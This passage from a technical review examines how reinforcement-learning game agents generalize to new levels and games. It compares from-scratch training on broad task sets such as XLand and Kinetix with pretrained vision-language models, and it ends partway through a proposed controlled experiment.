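
The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. If τ is 1, an expert's values of 2 and 1 for two actions become probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do values of 1,002 and 1,001. Because the targets are probabilities, they lie between 0 and 1 whatever the game's scores.

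Parisotto and colleagues trained a student no larger than one expert on eight games. In the last part of training, its average score was higher than the expert's in *Atlantis*, *Breakout* and *Enduro*. It reached 94% of the expert's score in *Boxing*, 78% in *Pong*, 68% in *Space Invaders*, 59% in *Crazy Climber* and 28% in *Seaquest*. The researchers suggest that the *Seaquest* expert, which played badly itself, was a poor teacher. These percentages do not measure negative transfer alone, since the student learned from experts rather than from rewards.

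To test transfer, they trained a larger student on 13 games, removed its output layer and used the remaining weights as the starting point for a DQN agent in a new game. The agent then learned from rewards in the usual way. The table compares it with an agent of the same design that started from random weights, after 5 million and 10 million frames of the new game:

| New game | Random weights: 5M | Pretrained: 5M | Random weights: 10M | Pretrained: 10M |
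|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 203 | 309 | 259 | 311 |
| *Star Gunner* | 1,508 | 4,000 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| *Video Pinball* | 10,383 | 57,114 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| *Krull* | 6,754 | 7,277 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| *Road Runner* | 26,639 | 23,391 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| *Gopher* | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| *Robotank* | 21.1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Pretraining clearly sped up learning in *Breakout*, *Star Gunner* and *Video Pinball*. After 3 million frames of *Breakout*, the pretrained agent scored 216, while the agent that started with random weights scored 29. Scores varied widely between measurements, so small differences in the table mean little. In *Video Pinball*, for example, the pretrained agent scored 34,908 after 9 million frames and 123,337 after 10 million.

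Parisotto and colleagues attribute the gains in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball* to the games' similarity to *Pong*, one of the 13 training games. In all three, the player has to keep a ball from leaving the screen, so a network that can already find the ball has less to learn. *Robotank* is the clearest case of negative transfer. The player controls a tank turret in a first-person, three-dimensional world, and none of the training games looked like that.

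A second type of student also learned to predict the experts' internal features. It gave a much larger head start in *Star Gunner*, with 36,070 points after 5 million frames, but helped less than the simpler student in *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*. Parisotto and colleagues stopped pretraining after 4 million frames per game because further training made the student less useful for new games, probably through overfitting.

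### Variants of the same game

Transfer should be easiest between versions of one game. Farebrother and colleagues had tested agents on nine of the variants built into Atari games. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used every variant of three games: 32 of *Space Invaders*, 24 of *Breakout* and 16 of *Freeway*. They trained specialist agents from scratch on each of the 72 variants for 200 million steps, using an improved version of Rainbow. They then tested the default version's specialists on all the other variants and expressed the scores as percentages of those of each variant's own specialists.

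Without further training, the default specialists kept much of their skill but usually scored below specialists trained on the variant. The loss depended on how the changes combined, not just on each change alone. The most harmful change in *Space Invaders* was widening the player's cannon, which made it easier for the aliens to hit. In *Breakout* it was a change in the scoring rules, and in *Freeway* it was denser traffic.

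In *Timed Breakout*, the ball and paddle behave as in the default game, but the player has to clear a single wall as fast as possible, and the screen shows the time instead of the score. Some default specialists did better there than specialists trained for just as long on the timed variant. Rusu and colleagues found the timed specialists' low scores surprising and did not explain them. Agents on Sonic levels had learned to rely on the timer, so the clock may have been a distraction here too. The low scores also show that 100% on this scale doesn't necessarily mean good play, since specialists were generally not close to the best possible score.

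Rusu and colleagues then trained the default specialists on each variant for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the original training. In most cases, the specialists improved and did better than agents trained on the variant from scratch for the same number of steps. The benefit of the earlier training varied a lot. It was smaller in *Freeway*, because agents starting from random weights often learned well in 10 million steps.

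For many variants, especially those that combined several changes, training on the default game was not the best preparation. For each variant, Rusu and colleagues found the three specialists from other variants that did best on it, and picked one of the three at random for every episode. In all three games, this worked better than using the default specialist, with a median above 40% of the score of the variant's own specialist. However, an agent in a new variant would first have to find out which specialists to use, and testing them all requires practice in that variant. Choosing at random from all the other specialists did not work as well, and in *Breakout* it did worse than always using the default specialist.

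## Training from scratch on very broad sets of tasks

Most agents trained from scratch start with random weights and train on one game or at most a few dozen. Either of these could explain why they generalize poorly to new tasks. Results from agents that start with random weights but train on millions of different tasks help separate the two explanations.

### How XLand generates tasks

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents from scratch at DeepMind on a very broad set of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment that each player sees in the first person. A program builds every task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a landscape of blocks and ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can pick up. The game gives each player its own goal, and the co-players are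 other agents.

Goals combine relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold" using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. The agent receives its goal as an input and earns 1 point for every time step in which the goal is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of 9 × 9 tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts, and that the goals allow more than 10^37 two-player games. The agents saw only a tiny sample of these. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last stage of training practised for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, using about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

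Many randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. The program therefore tests each task before training on it by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. With one example set of thresholds, it accepts a task only if random play averages less than 5 points, the agent beats random play by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, and the agent never scores more than 450. The thresholds change during training because a task that is too hard at the start may be useful later.

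Training ran through five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. No agent learned from human play, so everything the final agent knew came from practice in XLand that started from random weights.

Getting this process started took more than variety. The first two generations also used *self reward-play*, which rewards the agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, and so on, so that it keeps changing things. In a test with new agents, those trained with both self reward-play and the task filter scored at least one point in 84% of held-out tasks after 16 billion steps, while those trained without either learned nothing useful.

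### What the XLand agents did in unseen tasks

The main test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand. They kept both sets out of training and tested the agents zero-shot.

The final agent scored in 95% of the generated test tasks. The researchers examined the rest and found that a human could not have solved them either. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

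The agent counts as scoring here if it earns a single point out of a possible 900, so the 95% figure shows only that it rarely failed completely. A second measure compares the agent's score in each game with the best that a mixture of earlier agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% in nine games out of ten. This is good evidence of broad skill, but the percentages depend on how good the earlier agents were and do not show how close the agent came to perfect play.

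Some of the hand-written tasks differed a lot from anything in training. The agent had never played capture the flag, but it could fetch the opponent's cube and carry it back to its own base. In another task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a layout that never occurred in the training worlds. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a way up or just tends to move things around when it is stuck.

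The agent's failures also reflect its training. In tasks with a chasm, it fell in and stayed there. None of its training worlds had contained a place with no way out. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps.

Stooke and colleagues then trained the XLand agent for another 100 million steps on individual hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes per task. They compared it with new agents trained from random weights for the same 30 minutes. The new agents averaged about 9% of the 900-point maximum and scored zero on most tasks. The XLand agent averaged 39% before the extra training and 77% after it.

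Both agents started from random weights, so random initialization cannot explain this difference. The difference comes from the XLand agent's earlier training on millions of other tasks. That training took an extremely large amount of compute, which is left out when only the 30 minutes each agent spent on the new task are compared.

### An agent that learns over several tries

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They added rules to XLand that make objects react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may disappear and a purple cube may take their place. A task can hide some of its rules, and AdA then has to work them out by experimenting, as even a very skilled player would.

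AdA therefore gets several tries at the same task. The world resets after each try, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can use what it found out earlier. Its weights stay frozen during the test. Training AdA to learn this way is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an agent practises on many tasks to get better at learning new ones.

One version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Like the later XLand agents, it first imitated a teacher, a smaller network that had trained from scratch. AdA scored higher with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator.

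Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved over repeated tries, and AdA improved at least as fast as the humans on most tasks. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

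AdA's results also show that an agent can overfit even to hundreds of millions of tasks. Networks trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on held-out tasks than networks of the same size trained on 200 million. The larger of two network sizes gained more from the bigger pool, and Bauer and colleagues think this may be because large networks are especially prone to overfitting. The smaller pool is less varied than its size implies, since it combines just 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels for a single simple game, so it is unsurprising that an agent for a much broader set of tasks needs far more. Each comparison rests on one training run per setting, although the researchers report that results varied little between runs.

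### Choosing levels instead of drawing them at random

AdA did much worse when it trained on randomly drawn tasks than when a program chose tasks at the edge of its ability. The most successful way of choosing was a version of *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR), which researchers first developed for generated game levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes the original method, which works like this:

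1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether the agent gets a new level or one it has played before.
2. The agent plays the level and learns from it as usual.
3. The program scores the level by how wrong the agent's value function was during the episode.
4. It saves the score and notes when the agent played the level. Levels with high scores are then more likely to come up again.

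A simple formula for the error in step 3 appears in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025):

error = reward + value of the next situation − value of the current situation

If the value function predicts 5 more points, and one step later predicts 8 with no reward in between, the error is 0 + 8 − 5 = 3. The level's score is the average size of these errors over the episode. Large errors mean that the agent still misjudges the level, so it probably has more to learn there.

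The scores go out of date as the agent improves. PLR therefore also favours levels that the agent has not played for a while:

replay probability = (1 − ρ) × share by score + ρ × share by time since last play

Here is an invented example with three levels and ρ = 0.1, in which each level's share by score is simply proportional to its score:

| Level | Score | Share by score | Episodes since last play | Share by time | Replay probability |
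|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1 | 5% | 54.5% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 4 | 20% | 29.0% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 15 | 75% | 16.5% |

Level A comes up most often, but level C gets another chance, and its score changes if the agent has become worse at it.

On Procgen, PLR raised UCB-DrAC's average score on new levels to 176% of PPO's. It did this without adding training levels, by changing how much the agents practiced on each one.

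When a generator can make endless levels, the program has to select which ones to keep. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a version that stores a fixed number of levels. The program adds new levels with high scores and removes those with the worst scores.

Many of these methods try to estimate *regret*, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own return. If the best possible return is 10 and the agent gets 3, its regret is 7. Regret is 0 on an impossible level, where nobody can score, so choosing levels with high regret avoids impossible ones, while simply choosing levels where the agent does badly would include them. But nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated level, so the program needs a substitute for regret, such as PLR's value error. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret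 Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

Regret can also guide the creation of levels. A method called PAIRED trains a second agent to build levels on which the first agent's regret is high. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PAIRED adapts slowly, while PLR adapts quickly but cannot create levels, and proposes combining the two methods.

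### Kinetix: from random puzzles to hand-made ones

In preliminary tests for *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that PLR was no better than training on random levels in their set of tasks.

Kinetix generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. These few parts are enough to build a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. The agent receives a list of the shapes with their positions, speeds and other properties, rather than a picture.

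The generator discards levels that solve themselves if the agent does nothing, but it can't recognize impossible ones. Matthews and colleagues deal with those by choosing levels according to *learnability*:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0.25 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it always or never succeeds, so it excludes impossible levels. Value error is a less direct measure of whether the agent can learn from a level, which may be why PLR did not help, though the study did not establish this. Learnability works only in tasks that an agent either solves or fails.

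The agents started from random weights and trained with PPO for 5 billion steps. The test used 74 hand-made levels in three sizes. The agents solved most of the small levels zero-shot and fewer of the medium ones. On the large levels, they improved slowly and unevenly.

As in XLand, earlier practice made it easier to learn a particular task. In *Car-Ramp*, the car must first drive away from the goal to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level never succeeded in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level solved it about 5% of the time, and a little more training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels. More often the general agent just learned faster, and on at least one level it learned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

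### A million puzzles at once

The agents did poorly on large Kinetix levels partly because of how they were trained. When Beukman and colleagues ran the original set-up for longer, the agents stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse. The researchers kept PPO and the same way of choosing levels but ran over a million copies of the environment in parallel, 512 times as many as before, on 128 graphics processors. With this change, the agents kept improving up to a trillion steps.

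In their explanation, PPO estimates each update from a limited batch of play, and a small batch makes the estimate noisy. If the policy also changes a lot at each update, it keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. Using more copies provides more data for each update. It also makes PPO compare the new policy with an older one over more training steps, which limits how much the policy changes per batch relative to the amount of data.

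An experiment with 512 simulated robot bodies supports this account. After the agents stopped improving, the researchers limited policy changes more tightly and the agents improved again, so the network had still been able to learn more. When the researchers loosened the limit, performance fell back.

In Kinetix, a million copies also let the agent practise on many more different levels at once, which may explain some of the gain. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so it is unknown whether the longer training would also help on the hand-made ones. Even so, a from-scratch agent that stops improving on a broad set of tasks may not have reached the limit of what it can learn.

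### Fine-tuning and meta-learning on CoinRun

AdA learned new tasks through its memory, while the XLand and Kinetix agents learned them through *fine-tuning* (further training of the weights). *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared these two approaches in CoinRun.

Agents trained for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then had 2 million steps on each of 20 held-out levels. Ordinary PPO training followed by fine-tuning worked best for every number of training levels. Reptile, a meta-learning method that looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt, also improved on the new levels, but less. RL², which keeps its weights fixed on new levels and relies on memory, as AdA does, did not improve.

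AdA's success suggests that memory can work under better conditions. RL² used an LSTM, and Bauer and colleagues found that a simple recurrent memory did far worse on their tasks than a transformer, which can access earlier moments directly. AdA also trained on far more tasks, with more variety, and many of them could be solved only by remembering earlier tries.

When CoinRun agents had trained on more levels, fine-tuning them on each test level gave a clear advantage over starting from random weights. This comparison measures how quickly agents learn a level. It does not show that they generalize better after fine-tuning, because 2 million steps on one level are plenty to memorize it.

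### Many tasks in one world

In XLand and Kinetix, agents trained from random starting weights can handle new goals, layouts and machines if their training is varied enough. This is evidence that random starting weights alone do not make an agent narrow. But the tasks in each set have much in common. In XLand, the controls, the first-person view and the way objects move are always the same, and every landscape uses the same few kinds of blocks. The DeepMind Lab tasks, on which joint training helped IMPALA slightly, were alike in much the same way.

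This limit also applies to the hand-made tests. Matthews and colleagues note that their generator could in principle produce all 74 of the hand-made Kinetix levels, although the agent never trained on them. Some of XLand's hand-written tasks, such as the one with an upper floor and no ramp, differ more from the training tasks, but they use the same objects and physics.

The studies did not test either agent in a different simulator, which would be hard to do. The XLand agent takes a first-person image and a goal about coloured objects as input, while the Kinetix agent takes a list of shapes and acts by switching motors on and off. Each would need new input and output layers and further training to attempt the other's tasks.

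## Pretrained models on the same kinds of games

XLand and Kinetix agents became versatile by training on a huge variety of tasks. A pretrained model learns from varied images, text or recorded play before training on a particular game. Most recent studies use a *vision-language model*, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. To play, it receives the current screen and written instructions, then writes which button to press.

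### The baseline argument

Papers on pretrained game agents often begin by noting that agents trained from scratch are narrow. These agents learn all their responses from rewards in the training levels, so their policies end up tied to those levels. A pretrained model already has concepts and habits that it uses in many situations. Reinforcement learning adjusts these, so training on one game may also change what the model does in others.

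Suppose a pretrained network contains a signal that rises when danger is near in any game, and its tendency to jump is that signal times a weight. If training on one level raises the weight from 0.2 to 1, the agent now jumps at danger in every game where the signal works. A network trained from scratch has no such signal. If the enemy in its training level always stands beside a particular hill, training may instead strengthen its response to the hill, which doesn't change its behavior in games without that hill. But in a game where jumping is the wrong reaction, training makes only the pretrained agent worse.

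Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, argue that from-scratch agents are at a disadvantage because they have to learn both perception and control from nothing, while a pretrained model starts out more like a person picking up a new game. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, hypothesize that reinforcement learning on simple games strengthens general skills, such as spatial understanding and planning ahead, that the model also uses in other tasks.

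Other researchers doubt that pretraining changes so much. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that "broad pretraining expands available interfaces without removing game-specific structure". A pretrained model may understand instructions and operate the controls in many games, but it still has to handle each game's own rules and goals. The XLand results also suggest that a CoinRun agent's poor generalization may be due more to its few training levels than to its lack of pretraining.

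The number of levels that agents trained from scratch need is also sometimes exaggerated. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) cites the original CoinRun paper for the claim that agents often need "millions of different task permutations" before they generalize. In the CoinRun paper, the better network needed about 4,000 levels in CoinRun and 128,000 in the maze game.

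### Odysseus and the Mario games

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on *Super Mario Land*, a Game Boy platform game. On each turn, the model outputs a description of the screen, its reasoning about what to do and up to two buttons to press. The reward is the distance Mario moves to the right. They used PPO with a small convolutional network as the value function, and ignored actions with a negative advantage because this made training more stable.

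The comparison with a from-scratch agent covers one scenario in the first level, where Mario has to jump over a tall pipe while two enemies approach, and then deal with gaps and more enemies. The from-scratch agent, a Nature-CNN, trained with PPO on the same scenario and reward. It made only slow progress when it could use all 22 button combinations. With eight hand-picked combinations, it did much better, but it still needed about twice as many samples as the pretrained model to reach a similar best score.

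This result is about learning speed in a single scenario, and some of the curves may average only two runs. Each sample is one turn of play. The vision-language model needed fewer samples, but it probably took far more computation to train, because it has thousands of times as many weights as the small network and could write up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) before each move. Its prompt also explained the goal and what each button does, which the other agent had to discover.

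For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues first trained the model on about 5,000 screens from walkthrough videos, which a stronger model had annotated with descriptions, reasoning and actions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the game's first five levels. The average distance Mario covered on those levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The best general-purpose model they tested reached 513.

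They also tested the trained model in three less familiar settings. The figures are average improvements over the same model before any game training:

| Test | What was unfamiliar | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions in the five training levels | Starting point | 32.2% |
| Hand-picked positions in five other levels | Level | 41.5% |
| All 32 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* | Game | 23.1% |

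The training helped on other levels and in a related game, but far less than it did from the usual starting points of the training levels, where the distance grew more than fivefold. When play began elsewhere in those same levels, the improvement was only about a third. These figures are not strictly comparable, because starting halfway through a level leaves less distance to gain, but the drop suggests that the model learned its usual routes especially well.

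Shi and colleagues do not report testing the from-scratch network outside the scenario it trained on. Their experiment therefore shows that the pretrained agent generalizes to some extent, but not that it generalizes better than an agent trained from scratch.

The five levels held out from reinforcement learning were not entirely new to the model either, because the walkthrough screens came from all ten levels in the study. Training on those screens did not improve play by itself, but it made the later reinforcement learning more effective. More generally, a pretrained model's training data may have included pictures and descriptions of a famous game from the web, whereas an agent trained from scratch has never seen its test levels.

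### Training on one game and testing on others

Xie and colleagues tested wider transfer with a 7-billion-weight vision-language model. They used reinforcement learning on two simple tasks: choosing moves in a two-player version of *Snake*, and judging whether a 3D object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The trained model, *ViGaL*, then played seven Atari games without further training. These are the rewards it collected in 1,000 steps:

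| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 85 | 280 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 670 | 1,370 |
| *Seaquest* | 60 | 80 |
| *Alien* | 450 | 540 |
| *Frogger* | 5 | 7 |
| *Breakout* | 9 | 0 |
| *Pong* | −26 | −26 |
| Total | 1,253 | 2,251 |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that the total score nearly doubled, but *Ms. Pac-Man* accounts for 700 of the 998 added points because its scores are much larger than those of most other games. It also resembles *Snake*, because the player in both games steers through a grid toward things to eat. Scores on *Breakout* and *Pong*, which depend on timing a paddle, fell or stayed the same. An agent trained from scratch on *Pong* can learn to win almost every point. ViGaL's results show transfer to unfamiliar games, but the starting scores were very low and most of the gain came from one game.

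A newer study, *What Makes a Good Move?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), found much broader gains after training on a single game, *2048*, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones. From each of 1,024 positions, the study's method, *LightAct*, tries every possible move, lets the untrained model continue for up to nine more decisions, repeats this four times and averages the points gained. In one position, moving left and moving right both earned 24 points immediately, but the average gain after ten decisions was 67 points for left and 144 for right. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for choosing moves with higher averages.

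Only 1,024 positions sounds like very little experience, but the four moves, four repeats and ten decisions add up to as many as 163,840 decisions of play. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, one of which is *2048* itself:

| Model size | Progress: before | Progress: after | Tasks completed: before | Tasks completed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
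| 4 billion weights | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| 9 billion weights | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

It would be surprising if training on sliding tiles had taught these models to play platform and running games. The scores before training suggest that part of the gain may come from learning to reply in the correct format. In running games, the 4-billion model initially made only 8.2% progress, compared with 28.4% for the smaller 2-billion model. A model that often replied in the wrong format would start with a low score like this. After training, all three sizes reached between 46% and 50%. Invalid replies earn no reward during training, so the model learns to avoid them, which helps in every game. Yang and colleagues do not separate this effect from better play. Better formatting across 34 games would fit the idea that training a pretrained model has wide effects, but it would not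 show that the model had become better at playing.

Transfer to harder games has been small in absolute terms. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated household tasks and tested it on BALROG, a collection of difficult games. Its score rose from 3.9% to 6.0%, a relative gain of more than 50%, but the model still failed at nearly everything.

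Results outside games are mixed. Xie and colleagues report that ViGaL also improved on visual mathematics questions without training on any. Practice on *Snake* helped more with questions about coordinates, and practice on rotation helped more with those about angles and lengths, as expected if training strengthens particular skills. However, they prompted the model to reason mathematically in *Snake*, for example by calculating the distance to each apple, so the training was closer to mathematics than the game itself is. Shi and colleagues found almost no such effect from training on Mario. Their model's score rose from 69.0% to 70.8% on one general test, fell from 54.6% to 53.5% on a mathematics test, and did not change on a third test.

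### When narrow training hurts

*Negative transfer*, where learning one task worsens another, also occurs in pretrained models. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, built a collection of 179 generated visual tasks and used it to train a 7-billion-weight vision-language model on one game at a time. They then tested each version on four games. In *FrozenLake* the player crosses ice without falling into holes, and in *Sokoban* the player pushes boxes onto targets. Higher scores are better:

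| Trained on | *FrozenLake* | *2048* | *Minesweeper* | *Sokoban* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these games | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| *FrozenLake* | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| *2048* | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| *Minesweeper* | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| *Sokoban* | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on *FrozenLake* lowered the score in *2048* by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to default to cautious local moves, which is the wrong strategy in a game where each move rearranges the whole board.

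Meng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with six categories of single-answer puzzles, testing on puzzle types left out of training. Training on geometry lowered the score on other puzzles by 3.4 points and on algorithmic tasks by 1.1. The answer to many of the geometry tasks is one number that the model can read off the picture, and they think this taught it to answer quickly when it should have worked through the steps. Training on more varied categories, such as visual pattern and rotation problems, helped on a wider range of tasks.

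But these cases are exceptions. The two experiments contain 42 results for a game or category other than the one the model trained on. Scores rose in 36 and fell in six, three of those by no more than 0.3 points. Much of the improvement hardly depended on which task the model trained on. Training on any of the other three games raised the *FrozenLake* score from nearly zero to at least 26, so the model may have learned something as basic as how to give a valid answer.

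Gym-V therefore gives little support to the view that narrow training usually harms a pretrained model. Its negative results are consistent with the idea that training has wide effects, since a bad habit from *FrozenLake* that shows up in *2048* has also spread, but they show that these effects do not always help. Meng and colleagues did not train any network from scratch, so their tables cannot show whether pretrained models are more or less prone to this harm than networks trained from scratch.

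### NitroGen, with and without pretraining

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) makes a more even comparison, but without reinforcement learning. The NitroGen model learns by imitation, copying human players without receiving any reward. It was trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos in which players display their gamepad on the screen, and trained another network to identify the buttons they pressed. They then hid the gamepad display so that NitroGen could not simply copy it.

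To measure the value of this pretraining, Magne and colleagues took each of two games in turn, pretrained the network on all the other games, and then trained it further on the one left out. They compared it with a network of the same design trained only on data from that game, and used the same amount of computation for both. Pretraining improved the rate of task completion by an average of 10% in a *roguelike*, a game with generated levels, and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

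The 52% relative improvement that the paper highlights is for combat tasks in the role-playing game, with only 30 hours of recorded play to learn from. For example, if the from-scratch network completed 25% of these tasks, the pretrained one would complete 38%. The gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. This fits Luo and colleagues' view that pretraining helps much more with what games have in common than with what is specific to each.

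Magne and colleagues call these games unseen, but both networks trained on them before the test. The results therefore show that pretraining makes a new game easier to learn, much as earlier training did for the Atari and XLand agents. They do not show how well either network would play a game without practising it first, and they cannot show how far the effects of reinforcement learning spread. The paper does not specify whether the image-processing part of the "from scratch" network, a widely used pretrained design, began with random weights like the rest of the network.

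*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that a pretrained agent came close to the level of first-time human players in 3D web games it had not trained on. This is a stronger result about new games, but it compares the agent with people and other pretrained models, so it does not measure what pretraining added.

### Pretrained image features

A pretrained network can also be used for just the image-processing part of an agent. This should help if from-scratch agents fail on new levels because their image processing works only on their training levels. Schneider, Krug and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Dreamer and a second agent that also learns to predict what will happen next. They replaced most of each agent's image-processing layers with a pretrained network and did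 not update its weights during training.

The ten tasks were mostly simulated robot movements, but one resembled a game in which the agent picks up objects in 3D rooms. The agents trained with about 80% of the possible colours, sizes or arrangements and were tested on the rest. Agents that learned to process images from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pretrained features, and did better in the unfamiliar conditions. This may be because they predicted rewards more accurately. Unlike a frozen network, layers that train with the agent can adapt to what matters in the task.

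Jones and colleagues found the same thing when the change between training and testing was mild. Dreamer agents had to pick up objects on a table, and with new objects in slightly different places, from-scratch features again did better. The result reversed when something changed that had stayed constant throughout training. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale where random play is zero, so a fall of more than 100% means that the agent did worse than random:

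| Change | From scratch | Most robust pretrained version |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% |
| Driving in somewhat worse weather | 79% | 6% |
| Driving in fog, storm or darkness | 87% | 33% |

The most robust versions kept all or most of the pretrained weights frozen. When Jones and colleagues let training update all of the weights, the agents did well in familiar conditions, but their performance collapsed under the most severe changes, and their networks had lost much of their ability to classify ordinary photographs. Enough training can overwrite a pretrained model's concepts, and the agent may then be about as fragile as one that started from random weights. The baseline argument assumes that training adjusts those concepts, so it may not hold in such cases.

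Pretrained features did not speed up learning in either study. Both studies concern agents with a learned model of their world, and Jones and colleagues note that earlier work on other agents had mostly found pretrained features helpful. Their own experiments used two tasks, neither a game, and three runs of each version. Still, the results suggest that which agent does better depends on how the test level differs from the training levels. A Procgen test, with new layouts and artwork from the same generator, is closer to the mild changes under which from-scratch features did better.

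### What differs at once

Only four of these studies compare a pretrained network with a from-scratch one, and each comparison changes or leaves out something important:

| Study | What is pretrained | Network size | Written instructions | Test without practice in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Whole model | Very different | Pretrained agent only | No |
| Magne and colleagues | Whole model | Same | Neither agent | No |
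| Schneider and colleagues | Image processing | Different | Neither agent | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | Image processing | Different | Neither agent | Yes |

No study in the table compares a fully pretrained model with a from-scratch network of equal size on levels that neither was trained on. Magne and colleagues come closest to matching the sizes, but they used imitation learning. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the from-scratch image network had 5 million weights, while the pretrained ones had 21 million and 88 million. Size matters because wider networks generalized better on Procgen even when trained from scratch.

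Written instructions can matter as much as the starting weights. When Meng and colleagues removed the rules of *Sokoban* from the prompt, their pretrained model barely improved with training. In a task of finding the longest path in a picture, the model made little progress from the image alone but quickly approached the best possible score when it was also given a caption describing the image. In *Minesweeper*, however, the model did better without the rules. Still, a network trained from scratch on only pixels has a harder problem than a model that can read how the game works.

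The two kinds of agent also play under different time pressure. A small network picks a button almost instantly, while a large model may take seconds, so researchers usually pause the game while it thinks. In one study that Luo and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the game kept running. The score of an 8-billion-weight model built for game control fell by only 4.4 points, to 29.5.

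Variety of data is the hardest difference to remove, because a pretrained model's starting weights already come from varied training. A CoinRun agent with 500 levels has trained only on those levels, while NitroGen was trained on more than 1,000 games before the test game. If NitroGen learns faster, the reason could be that its data was more varied, that there was more of it, or that it came from skilled human players.

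### A comparison that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would use one network design and vary only its starting weights. Some copies would start with random weights, some with weights pretrained on ordinary images and text, and some with weights pretrained on other games. All would have the same output layer, with one number per button, because a network with random weights cannot write button names. They would train with the same algorithm on the same 200, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of a game. Half of the copies in each group would also receive written instructions, encoded in the same way for all. Repeating the experiment with a smaller design would show how much the results depend on network size.

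Every copy should play both the training levels and new ones before reinforcement learning as well as after it. Otherwise it is easy to credit reinforcement learning with skill that the pretrained model already had. A useful measure is

carry-over = gain on new levels / gain on training levels

Here is an invented example, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Start | Training levels: before | Training levels: after | New levels: before | New levels: after | Gap after | Carry-over |
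|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
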